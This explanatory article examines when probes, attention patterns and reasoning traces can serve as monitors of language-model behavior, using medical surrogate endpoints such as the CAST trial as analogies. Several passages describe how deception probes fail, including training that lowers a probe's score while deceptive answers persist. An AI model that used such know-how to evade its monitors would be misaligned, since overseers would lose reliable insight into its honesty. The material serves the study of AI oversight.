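# When a non-causal internal signal can be trusted as a monitor of model behavior

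## Internal signals and the jobs given to a monitor

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. People who build or run one often need to know things its output does not show, such as whether an answer is a guess, whether the model has learned a rule or a shortcut, or whether a confident statement is a lie. To find out, they take a *readout*, which is any measurement from inside the model or from its written reasoning. A *monitor* is a readout that someone watches to learn about an *outcome*, meaning the behavior or result they would measure directly if they could.

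Some internal signals help cause the outcome they are used to predict, while others only correlate with it, and often nobody knows which kind a given signal is. Medicine has had the same problem for decades, because doctors use blood tests and scans in place of outcomes, such as survival, that take years to observe. A measurement can work well for one medical purpose and badly for another.

### Where readouts come from

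Most current language models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The vector at a given layer and token is an *activation*.

Information moves between tokens through attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for what a head does. Written out for a single token *i*, it has two steps, first the weights and then the output:

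$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To process token *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including *i*, then divides each result by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these results into positive weights that sum to 1, called the *attention pattern*. If the weights for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head passes on a mixture of their values in those proportions.

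An attention pattern enters the computation, but later parts of the network may not use the mixture it produces. Kadem and Zheng recount that early work tended to assume they did, until experiments showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions.

After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace can influence the answer. But activations also carry information forward, so the answer need not depend on the content of the written steps.

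A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and records the activation *h* at one layer. Without changing the model, the researcher then fits a logistic regression, which finds a vector *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe does well on statements that were not in its training data, the property is *decodable* at that layer, but this does not show that the model uses the property.

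### Changing the signal to see what happens

To find out, researchers intervene on the model. In *ablation*, they disable or neutralize a component and compare the model's behavior before and after. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the usual replacements for the component's activation: zeros, its average over a dataset, or the same component's activation on a different input. Most people use *patching* to mean swapping in an activation from another run.

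Their worked example uses a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms. They recorded its activations on a vacuum cleaner, then ran it on rain and inserted the vacuum-cleaner activation at one module of the first block. The model's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction switched. Inserting the activation at the same module in the second or third block also switched the prediction, but doing so in later blocks did not, so the early modules carry the information that decides between the two sounds.

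For a probe, the common version deletes only the direction that the probe found:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where ŵ is *w* scaled to length one. For attention, a researcher can force a head to spread its weight evenly over all earlier tokens, which wipes out the pattern and leaves the rest of the head running. *Steering* pushes the signal up or down instead of deleting it, by adding a vector to the activations or rescaling a head's output. Kadem and Zheng describe a case in which researchers reversed the sign of heads specialized for color, and a model that captions images stopped mentioning colors.

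All of these tools can give misleading results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a model into states it never normally reaches. Any damage after such an ablation may therefore come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the original activations.

### What "non-causal" covers

A readout is *non-causal* when removing or altering it does not change the outcome in the way its correlation would suggest. The outcome may stay the same or change in the opposite direction. People also use the term loosely for readouts that nobody has tested this way.

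*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. It uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many separate features) to find the features the probe weights most, and reports that the model's own True/False answer is sensitive to few of them. Ablating these shared features, which matter to both the probe and the answer, flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating equally large sets of probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and random sets 1 percent, though the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading far more than the shared ones did. In a repeat over five random seeds, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 10.5 percent against 5.9, so removing the probe-only features had a small effect on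 answers rather than none.

Intervening on a signal can have no effect because the information appears too late to influence the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe can accurately decode the count from the image patches that contain objects, but those activations have no influence on the answer. The suggested explanation is that attention no longer carries the count to the token the model uses to answer. In the middle layers, the object patches do influence the answer, although a probe can barely decode the count from them.

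A null result from an ablation, though, is evidence that a signal is non-causal only if the ablation removed the signal. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that ablating a single direction often fails to do this. Suppose an activation stores a fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy, and so can the model. When Jiang retrained probes on ablated activations, they recovered their original accuracy in every case he checked. He then removed more directions until no linear probe could beat chance. One pretrained model lost 0.02 percent of its accuracy on a task when a single direction was removed, and almost all of it when the whole subspace was removed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports a null result but draws no causal conclusion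 from it, because most of the information was still decodable after the ablation at one of the two layers tested.

Less often, removing a predictive signal strengthens the behavior it predicts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses and found attention heads whose presence predicted that a model would apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. When they flattened all attention patterns, models with one type of these heads followed the rule better than before, so the pattern had hindered the behavior it predicted. The same ablation barely changed accuracy on familiar strings, so even a sound causal finding may hold only for the inputs tested.

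The remaining readouts have never been ablated. If a probe has a published accuracy but no intervention has tested it, we don't know whether the signal it reads affects the model's behavior. Calling that signal non-causal means only that no one has shown a causal effect. Anyone who relies on such a readout has to plan for the possibility that there is none.

### The barometer

A signal can predict something it does not cause if the two share a cause. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both, and forcing the needle up does not prevent the storm. Similarly, one internal state in a model can produce both the readout and the behavior.

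In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, some internal state is present in 100. When the state is present, 80 percent of answers are false and a probe fires on 90 percent. When it is absent, both figures are 10 percent. Whether the probe fires and whether the answer is false are independent once the state is known. The probe then fires on 180 answers, of which 81 (45 percent) are false. Of the 820 answers where it does not fire, 89 (11 percent) are false. The probe is therefore informative, but disabling whatever makes it fire, while leaving the state alone, would not change the total of 170 false answers.

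Clinical statisticians know that a marker can correlate with an outcome without causing it. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that a low-risk cancer patient tends to do well on an early measurement and also to live longer, while a high-risk patient does badly on both. The two will therefore correlate even if a drug's effect on one is independent of its effect on the other. The statistician Thomas Fleming, in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), lists reasons why such markers fail, the first being that the marker may not lie on the path by which the disease causes harm.

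### Three jobs

Whether any of this matters depends on the monitor's job. A monitor may have to **flag a single case**, such as an answer that looks deceptive and should go to a human reviewer. A developer may also use it to **judge whether a change to the model helped**, checking whether the readout improved because checking the outcome itself would take too long. The change, called a *treatment*, might be a new prompt, an ablation or further training. Finally, the readout can **serve as a target in training**, which adjusts the model's weights to improve the readout.

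Medicine has separate names for these uses. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), part of the agencies' shared BEST vocabulary, defines a *diagnostic biomarker* as one that detects or confirms a disease, and a *monitoring biomarker* as one that doctors measure repeatedly to follow a patient's condition. Both correspond to flagging. In a clinical trial, a *surrogate endpoint* stands in for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Using one corresponds to judging a change. Many trials depend on this substitution. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17 and 78 percent of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

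These names describe how a measurement is used, so one measurement can have several. The group's chapter *Monitoring Biomarker* (2016) describes the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood as a guide to treating individual patients. The same measurement is also a *validated* surrogate endpoint, which means regulators can approve a drug based on its effect on that measurement. This second use required separate evidence. According to another chapter, *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), validation generally takes a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome.

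A training target has a looser medical parallel in a measurement that doctors use to adjust treatment. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) gives the example of doctors adjusting a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to keep a clotting measurement within a set range.

### Why good flagging is not enough

*Rejection markers in kidney transplantation* notes that diagnostic tests are usually evaluated by sensitivity (the share of true cases the test detects), specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly identifies as negative) and the area under a curve that plots the trade-off between them (*AUROC*). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

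Suppose a probe scores two deceptive answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These form six pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose that further training lowers every score by 0.1 but changes none of the answers. The ranking is the same and the AUROC is still 0.83, so if the threshold is also lowered by 0.1, the probe flags cases exactly as well as before. But the average score has dropped from 0.48 to 0.38. A developer who judged the training by that average would report progress against deception, even though two in five answers would still be deceptive.

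A readout can be used for flagging if it correlates with the outcome across the cases at hand. Using it to judge a treatment requires that changes in the readout track changes in the outcome. In the barometer picture, a treatment can act on the shared state, on the readout alone, or on the outcome alone, and we can expect the readout and outcome to move together only in the first case. Buyse and colleagues similarly say that agreement from patient to patient helps doctors manage patients, while drug development needs agreement between treatment effects, which only a comparison across several randomized trials can establish. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls correlation across individuals necessary but not sufficient for this purpose, and cites heart-rhythm drugs that improved the marker but increased deaths.

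Knowing whether an internal signal plays a causal role is not enough to decide whether it can be trusted as a monitor. Buyse and colleagues note that treatment effects on a surrogate can predict effects on survival even when the surrogate is not on the causal path. They also describe how a fully causal surrogate can fail. If doctors see a poor reading and switch the patient to a more aggressive therapy, the original treatment's effect on the surrogate may no longer be linked to its effect on survival.

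Training on a readout is more likely to make it unreliable than either of the other jobs, because training searches for any change that moves the readout, while a single treatment may only happen to move the readout alone. With a linear probe, shifting every activation slightly against *w* lowers the score regardless of what the model writes, and training rewards that shift as much as a real change in behavior. A doctor prescribing warfarin adjusts only the dose, and knows from patients with an irregular heartbeat how clotting measurements relate to strokes and bleeds. A training run can adjust billions of weights, and nobody has checked beforehand which of them move the probe without changing the behavior.

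## The heart-rhythm drugs that improved the signal and raised deaths

The heart-rhythm drugs that the FDA-NIH group cites are medicine's best-known case of a good warning sign giving the wrong verdict on a treatment.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start early, in the ventricles (the heart's lower chambers). By the 1980s cardiologists had strong evidence that patients with these beats were more likely to die. Among 1,739 male survivors whose heartbeats were monitored for an hour, 25 percent of those with the most worrying patterns died suddenly of heart disease within five years, compared with 6 percent of those with no extra beats. *Prognostic significance of ventricular ectopic activity in survivors of acute myocardial infarction* accounted for 16 other known risk factors and still found the odds of death 2.3 to 2.7 times as high in patients with extra beats.

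Cardiologists also had a plausible mechanism, because a badly timed extra beat can set off the chaotic rhythm that stops the heart. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well. According to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012), more than a quarter of a million Americans a year were taking them after heart attacks before any large trial had checked whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

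### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987 and planned to enroll 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly and adjusted the treatment to suppress the extra beats, which they tracked with a portable recorder. Only patients whose extra beats were largely suppressed went on to the randomized stage, in which they received either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first stage and 1,727 of them (75 percent) had gone on to the second.

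This design favored the drugs. Everyone in the drug group had already shown the desired change in the signal, so a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result. The investigators were mainly looking for a benefit. DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that they set a formal statistical boundary for stopping early if the drugs helped, but only an advisory one for harm.

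In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), over a mean of ten months. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that the drugs tripled the death rate, but by the final count it was about 2.4 times the placebo rate.

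The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack or chronic heart failure, killed another 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Milder events (fainting, new heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances) were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor following a patient on one of these drugs would typically have seen fewer extra beats and nothing alarming.

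The investigators could not explain the deaths at the time. The likely mechanism, described by Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, is that the drugs slow electrical conduction, which is dangerous in tissue that is short of blood. The slowed signal can circle back and re-excite muscle it has already passed through, starting a new arrhythmia. Subgroup results fit this account. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks, which tend to leave more living but poorly supplied muscle, and by 1.7 after Q-wave heart attacks.

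Moricizine, the third drug in the trial, had not shown the same harm by 1989, so the investigators continued with it alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the protocol to recruit patients who had weakened hearts, were within 90 days of a heart attack, and were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They also added a comparison group to the first weeks of treatment. Everyone in the original trial had taken a drug during those weeks, so nobody could tell whether starting treatment was itself dangerous.

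In the first 14 days of the second Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who took placebo or nothing. Among patients who continued long term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators put the odds of finding a survival benefit below 8 percent and stopped the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) repeats their verdict that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful", though the clear harm came in the first two weeks.

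### A sound marker and a false judge

CAST showed that suppressing extra beats with these drugs did not save lives. That result does not contradict the earlier evidence that the beats were a sign of risk, which came from following patients to see who died. A cardiologist in 1990 could still reasonably have watched an untreated patient with frequent extra beats more closely, while refusing to prescribe flecainide to suppress them.

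It is harder to establish from the trial itself whether the extra beats remained a good marker. *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found no relation between the frequency of extra beats and deaths in the placebo group. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) lists significant predictors of death in those patients, such as diabetes and a weak heart, and beat frequency is not among them. But this is weak evidence against the marker, because the placebo group had only 26 deaths and the trial had admitted only people with at least six extra beats an hour that a drug could suppress. Even if patients with many extra beats are more likely to die than patients with none, beat frequency may predict little within a group where everyone has them.

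Denes and colleagues found that, among patients taking the drugs, those with more frequent beats died more often. The frequency of the beats therefore helped to identify which of these patients were in most danger, even though reducing the beats had been the wrong reason to prescribe the drugs.

Without a placebo group, the drugs might have looked like a success. Across both trials, the 1,778 patients whose beats were easy to suppress had 41 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths than the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of that gap remained after adjusting for other differences. A doctor comparing patients who responded with those who did not could have concluded that suppression saved lives, but responding to treatment was largely a sign of a healthier heart.

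A model developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a new system prompt lowers a deception probe's score on most test questions, and the answers are more honest where the score fell than where it did not. The prompt may still not have made the model more honest, because the score may have been easier to lower on questions the model would have answered honestly anyway. To find out, the developer would have to compare these answers with the model's answers to the same questions under the old prompt.

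### Four ways a surrogate can fail

CAST became a standard example in Fleming and DeMets (1996), *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, which sorts the ways a surrogate can mislead into four patterns, based on how the disease, surrogate, treatment and outcome are related.

The surrogate may lie off the causal path, like the barometer. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. The amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the cell count and the risk of transmission. Fleming and Powers argue that raising the count late in pregnancy with the drug interleukin-2 would therefore not protect the baby, while lowering the amount of virus could. They put the prostate cancer marker PSA in the same group because the tumor, not PSA, causes the harm, although PSA is useful for diagnosis and for estimating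 a patient's prospects.

A treatment can also affect only the path to the outcome that the surrogate measures, even though other paths lead to the same outcome. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the one that produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures prevented 58 percent of cases, while the other prevented 85 percent. The more effective vaccine contained additional components of the bacterium, and the immune response to them probably explains the difference.

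Finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, raised a similar worry. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, whose main results appeared in 2003, doctors found prostate cancer in 18.4 percent of men on finasteride and 24.4 percent on placebo. But 37 percent of the graded tumors in the finasteride group were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill, against 22 percent in the placebo group. A count of cancers would exaggerate the drug's value if it mainly prevented tumors that seldom kill. Some doctors also feared that finasteride was promoting high-grade tumors.

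Later work made the feared harm seem much less likely. A biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate, so it is more likely to hit a high-grade tumor in a gland that the drug has shrunk. *Long-Term Effects of Finasteride on Prostate Cancer Mortality* (Goodman et al., 2019) followed the men for a median of 18 years and counted 42 deaths from prostate cancer in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group. The difference is too small to establish a benefit, but the counts show no sign of the feared harm. The share of high-grade tumors was a surrogate for deaths, and the drug had changed how well doctors could measure it.

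In the third pattern, the treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. When researchers planned a trial of gamma-interferon, they considered using bacterial killing as the main measure so that fewer children would need placebo injections, but they decided to count infections instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70 percent and had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the researchers would have rejected a treatment that worked if they had relied on the surrogate. A developer who relies on a monitor can make the same mistake if training makes a model more honest without changing the activations that a probe reads.

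Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome in ways the surrogate does not measure. Fleming puts CAST in this category. The drugs raised deaths in the trial, but it measured only their net effect, so it does not show whether suppressing the beats did some good that the drugs' other effects outweighed, or no good at all.

Hormone therapy after menopause is a similar case. Estrogen with progestin lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, so doctors expected the therapy to protect the heart. The 2002 results of the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, showed that heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease were 29 percent more frequent on the hormones. The final analysis put the increase at 24 percent, on the edge of statistical significance, and still showed no protective effect.

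A surrogate can correlate strongly with survival even when a treatment that improves it harms patients. In a trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure, the surrogate was hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, which the drug Epogen raises. In both the standard-dose and high-dose groups, patients with higher hematocrit died less often, with a 30 percent lower risk of death for each additional 10 points. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points, so Fleming said in his National Academies talk that one would have expected at least 25 percent fewer deaths. Instead, the rate of death or heart attack rose by about 30 percent, probably in part because the drug promotes blood clots. Checking whether hematocrit still predicted survival on the high dose would not have revealed this harm, because the correlation held in that group.

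### The case for using surrogates anyway

Waiting for the true outcome also has drawbacks. A drug can change the count of extra beats in most patients within days, whereas only 26 of 743 placebo patients in CAST died in ten months. DeMets lists four advantages of surrogates: smaller samples, shorter follow-up, ease and lower cost. For people with a fatal disease and no good treatment, a trial that takes years may finish too late.

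Trials have also supported some surrogates. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis of blood pressure that used randomized trials with about 500,000 patients and examined several classes of drugs separately. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well but its effect on heart failure poorly. Fleming and Powers still warn against applying such a result to a new kind of drug. Cholesterol measures had worked as surrogates for statins, but when researchers added torcetrapib, which improved those measures further by a different mechanism, deaths rose and the trial was stopped early.

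In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began an *accelerated approval* program that uses surrogates to approve drugs sooner. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial doesn't show it.

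Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. In 20 of them (43 percent), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, in many cases because the drug had improved another surrogate, such as the time before a tumor grows. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still undecided. Some of the other 26 drugs may still be useful, since a trial that measures tumor growth can miss a gain in survival, but years after approval nobody had shown either benefit.

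Defenders of accelerated approval can answer that the FDA should enforce the requirement for confirmatory trials. Trials that had already begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval led to quicker decisions, either full approval or withdrawal, and since the end of 2022 the agency has been able to require this early start. Starting early shortens the period in which patients take an unproven drug, but it does not make the surrogate a better predictor of which drugs work.

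Critics also object that small, short trials are poor at detecting harm. Fleming and Powers point out that such trials give regulators less safety data as well as weaker evidence of benefit. If CAST had enrolled only 100 patients per group and followed them for ten months, about eight would have died on the drugs and three or four on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That trial would still have been more than large enough to show that the drugs suppressed extra beats.

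## How medical statisticians test a substitute measure

The statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal test of a surrogate endpoint in 1989. Statisticians have since proposed many more, and Weir and Taylor (2022) list over thirty in *Informed decision-making*. The tests differ on whether the surrogate must help cause the outcome, which matters just as much for monitors. Some require this, while others require only that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome.

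In the formulas below, *Z* is the treatment a patient gets (1 for the new treatment, 0 for the control), *S* is the surrogate and *Y* is the outcome.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice called a surrogate valid if a test of whether the treatment affects *S* is also a valid test of whether it affects *Y*. To make this checkable, he required that

$$P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)$$

In words, once you know a patient's surrogate value, learning their treatment does not change your prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so that *P(Y | S)* differs from *P(Y)*, and the treatment must affect the surrogate. Without these two conditions, a coin toss would qualify as a surrogate whenever the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

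Analysts usually check the criterion with two regressions, one without the surrogate and one with it:

$$Y=\mu+\beta Z+\varepsilon,\qquad Y=\mu'+\beta_S Z+\gamma S+\varepsilon'$$

*Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) gives four working criteria for testing a surrogate *S* for an outcome *Y*. The treatment must significantly affect *S*, its total effect on *Y* (β) must be significant, *S* must significantly affect *Y*, and the treatment effect on *Y* that remains after adjusting for *S* (β_S) must be zero. Buyse and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that a treatment's effect on survival may pass through the surrogate entirely, partly or not at all. β_S should be zero only in the first case.

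This is hard to establish because a trial can show that β_S differs from zero but never that it equals zero. A small trial will often find no significant difference from zero just because it is small, so weak data make a surrogate look good. The working version also excludes trials in which a drug moved the surrogate but had no clear effect on the outcome, even though these trials are among the best for exposing a bad surrogate.

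A surrogate can also fail the criterion even though it leads to the right conclusion. In the barometer example, a hidden state occurs in 100 of 1,000 answers and makes both false answers and probe firings more likely. Suppose further training halves the number of answers with the state, to 50, and changes nothing else. The probe now fires on 140 answers instead of 180, and 135 answers are false instead of 170. A developer who relied on the probe would correctly conclude that the training helped. But among answers where the probe fires, the false share drops from 45 percent to 32.5 percent. The probe therefore fails Prentice's criterion, because knowing whether the model had the extra training still helps predict whether an answer is false, even when the probe's output is known.

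Now suppose the probe fired exactly when the state was present. Both before and after training, 80 percent of the answers it flagged would be false, as would 10 percent of the answers it didn't flag. The probe would pass Prentice's test even though its firing had no influence on any answer. So a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's equation without causing the outcome, as long as it captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

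The opposite error is possible too. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomization does not prevent confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, because doctors measure the surrogate after treatment begins. A patient's general health can influence both, which can push β_S toward zero or away from it.

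In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits Prentice with showing that surrogates need formal statistical criteria, but thinks his definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding a good surrogate. The 2024 guideline for trial reports, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* by Manyara, Davies and colleagues, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

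### The proportion of the effect explained

Since few surrogates could be expected to capture a treatment's whole effect, Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 to measure how much of it they capture:

$$PE=1-\frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If a treatment lowers a symptom score by 4 points, but by only 1 point after adjusting for the surrogate, the *proportion explained* is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect*, call such a measure a useful concept. People like it because it gives a single percentage instead of a pass or fail.

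The quantity is not really a proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 100 percent. Suppose the drug lowers the score by 4 points overall but raises it by 1 point when patients with the same surrogate value are compared. Then β_S has the opposite sign from β, and the formula gives 125 percent. If the adjusted effect is instead a reduction of 5 points, larger than the total, the formula gives −25 percent. Both results can arise even when the data are correct, the first when a drug helps through the surrogate but does harm by another route, and the second when it makes the surrogate worse but helps more by another route.

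The proportion explained is also unstable, because it divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. Suppose the 4-point effect has a standard error of 2, which makes it just statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 7.92 points. Even if we knew that the surrogate accounted for exactly 3 points, the proportion explained could be anything from 38 percent to well over 3,000 percent. Halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many patients, still leaves a range of 50 to 147 percent. Most trials are designed with only enough patients to detect the treatment effect, which is too few for this calculation.

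### A perfect correlation that gives the wrong answer

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that these difficulties can affect even a surrogate that correlates perfectly with the true outcome. The argument uses a graph with one straight line for each arm of a trial, and it is easy to illustrate with numbers.

Let *S* be the surrogate and *Y* a bad outcome, such as the amount of organ damage. In the control group, *Y* = *S* for every patient. In the treated group, *Y* = 1.5*S* for every patient. The correlation between *S* and *Y* is 1 in both groups, but the treatment lowers the mean of *S* from 10 to 8 and raises the mean of *Y* from 10 to 12.

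The treatment changed what a given surrogate value means. A patient with a reading of 8 has damage of 8 in the control group but 12 in the treated group, which violates Prentice's criterion. If the two groups' lines coincided, a lower surrogate would always mean a better outcome. An investigator could also get the right answer with different lines by predicting them accurately from earlier studies, but Baker and Kramer think this is seldom possible, because each earlier study tested a somewhat different treatment and will have produced a somewhat different line.

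They also describe a realistic way the slopes could differ. Most colon cancers are thought to begin as adenomas, small benign growths, and two trials in 2003 had found that aspirin reduced the number of people with adenomas. Suppose every colon cancer starts this way, but only "bad" adenomas can turn into cancer. The risk of cancer is then the chance of having an adenoma, times the chance that it is bad, times the chance that a bad one progresses. With invented figures, the risk might be 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 5 percent, in the control group and 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 6 percent, in the treated group. In this example, the drug prevents a quarter of adenomas, mostly harmless ones, but cancers increase.

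In this example, the surrogate lies on the only path to the outcome, because nobody gets cancer without first having an adenoma. Counting adenomas still gives the wrong answer. Baker and Kramer thought the finasteride trial showed the same pattern. The trial's long follow-up has since undercut that claim, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the adenoma example.

A probe can fail in the same way. Suppose a deception probe flags every deceptive answer along with some honest ones. Before training, it flags 10 percent of answers, and 40 percent of those are deceptive. After training, it flags 8 percent, and 60 percent of those are deceptive. The flag rate falls by a fifth, but deceptive answers rise from 4 to 4.8 percent of all answers.

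### Principal stratification

Prentice's criterion compares treated and untreated patients who have the same value of a surrogate marker, but these patients may differ greatly in other ways. If a drug lowers the marker in almost everyone, a treated patient whose marker is still high is probably sicker than an untreated patient with the same value.

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. They imagine that each patient has two surrogate values, *S*(0) without the treatment and *S*(1) with it, and likewise two outcomes, *Y*(0) and *Y*(1). They then group patients by the pair of surrogate values. A patient belongs to the same group, or *principal stratum*, whichever treatment the trial assigns, so a comparison within a stratum is still a fair randomized comparison. *S* is a *principal surrogate* if, for every value *s*,

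$$P\big(Y(1)\mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big)=P\big(Y(0)\mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big)$$

This means that the treatment affects the outcome only among patients whose surrogate it also affects, a property Frangakis and Rubin call *causal necessity*. They also wanted the surrogate to predict outcomes well in future studies that measure only *S*. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that, for a good surrogate, the treatment should have some effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate does change. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens turned the idea into a scale by measuring how well the treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the clinical outcome.

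The trouble is that nobody can observe both *S*(0) and *S*(1) in one patient, so nobody knows who belongs to which stratum. Deliorman, Stijven and colleagues (2024), in *A Reflection on the Impact of Misspecifying Unidentifiable Causal Inference Models*, study a related measure, the correlation between a treatment's effect on a patient's surrogate and its effect on the same patient's outcome. If the variances are equal in both arms, it is

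$$\rho_\Delta=\frac{\rho_{Y_0S_0}+\rho_{Y_1S_1}-\rho_{Y_1S_0}-\rho_{Y_0S_1}}{2\sqrt{(1-\rho_{Y_0Y_1})(1-\rho_{S_0S_1})}}$$

Trial data show only the first two correlations in the numerator, because each of the other four pairs a patient's value under one treatment with the same patient's value under the other. Suppose the two observable correlations are 0.8 and both correlations in the denominator are 0.5. Then ρ_Δ is 0.9 if the other two correlations in the numerator are 0.35, which makes the surrogate look excellent, but 0.3 if they are 0.65, which makes it look poor. The data fit both assumptions equally well. When Deliorman and colleagues analyzed two real datasets with several models that fitted equally well, the results could depend on which model they used.

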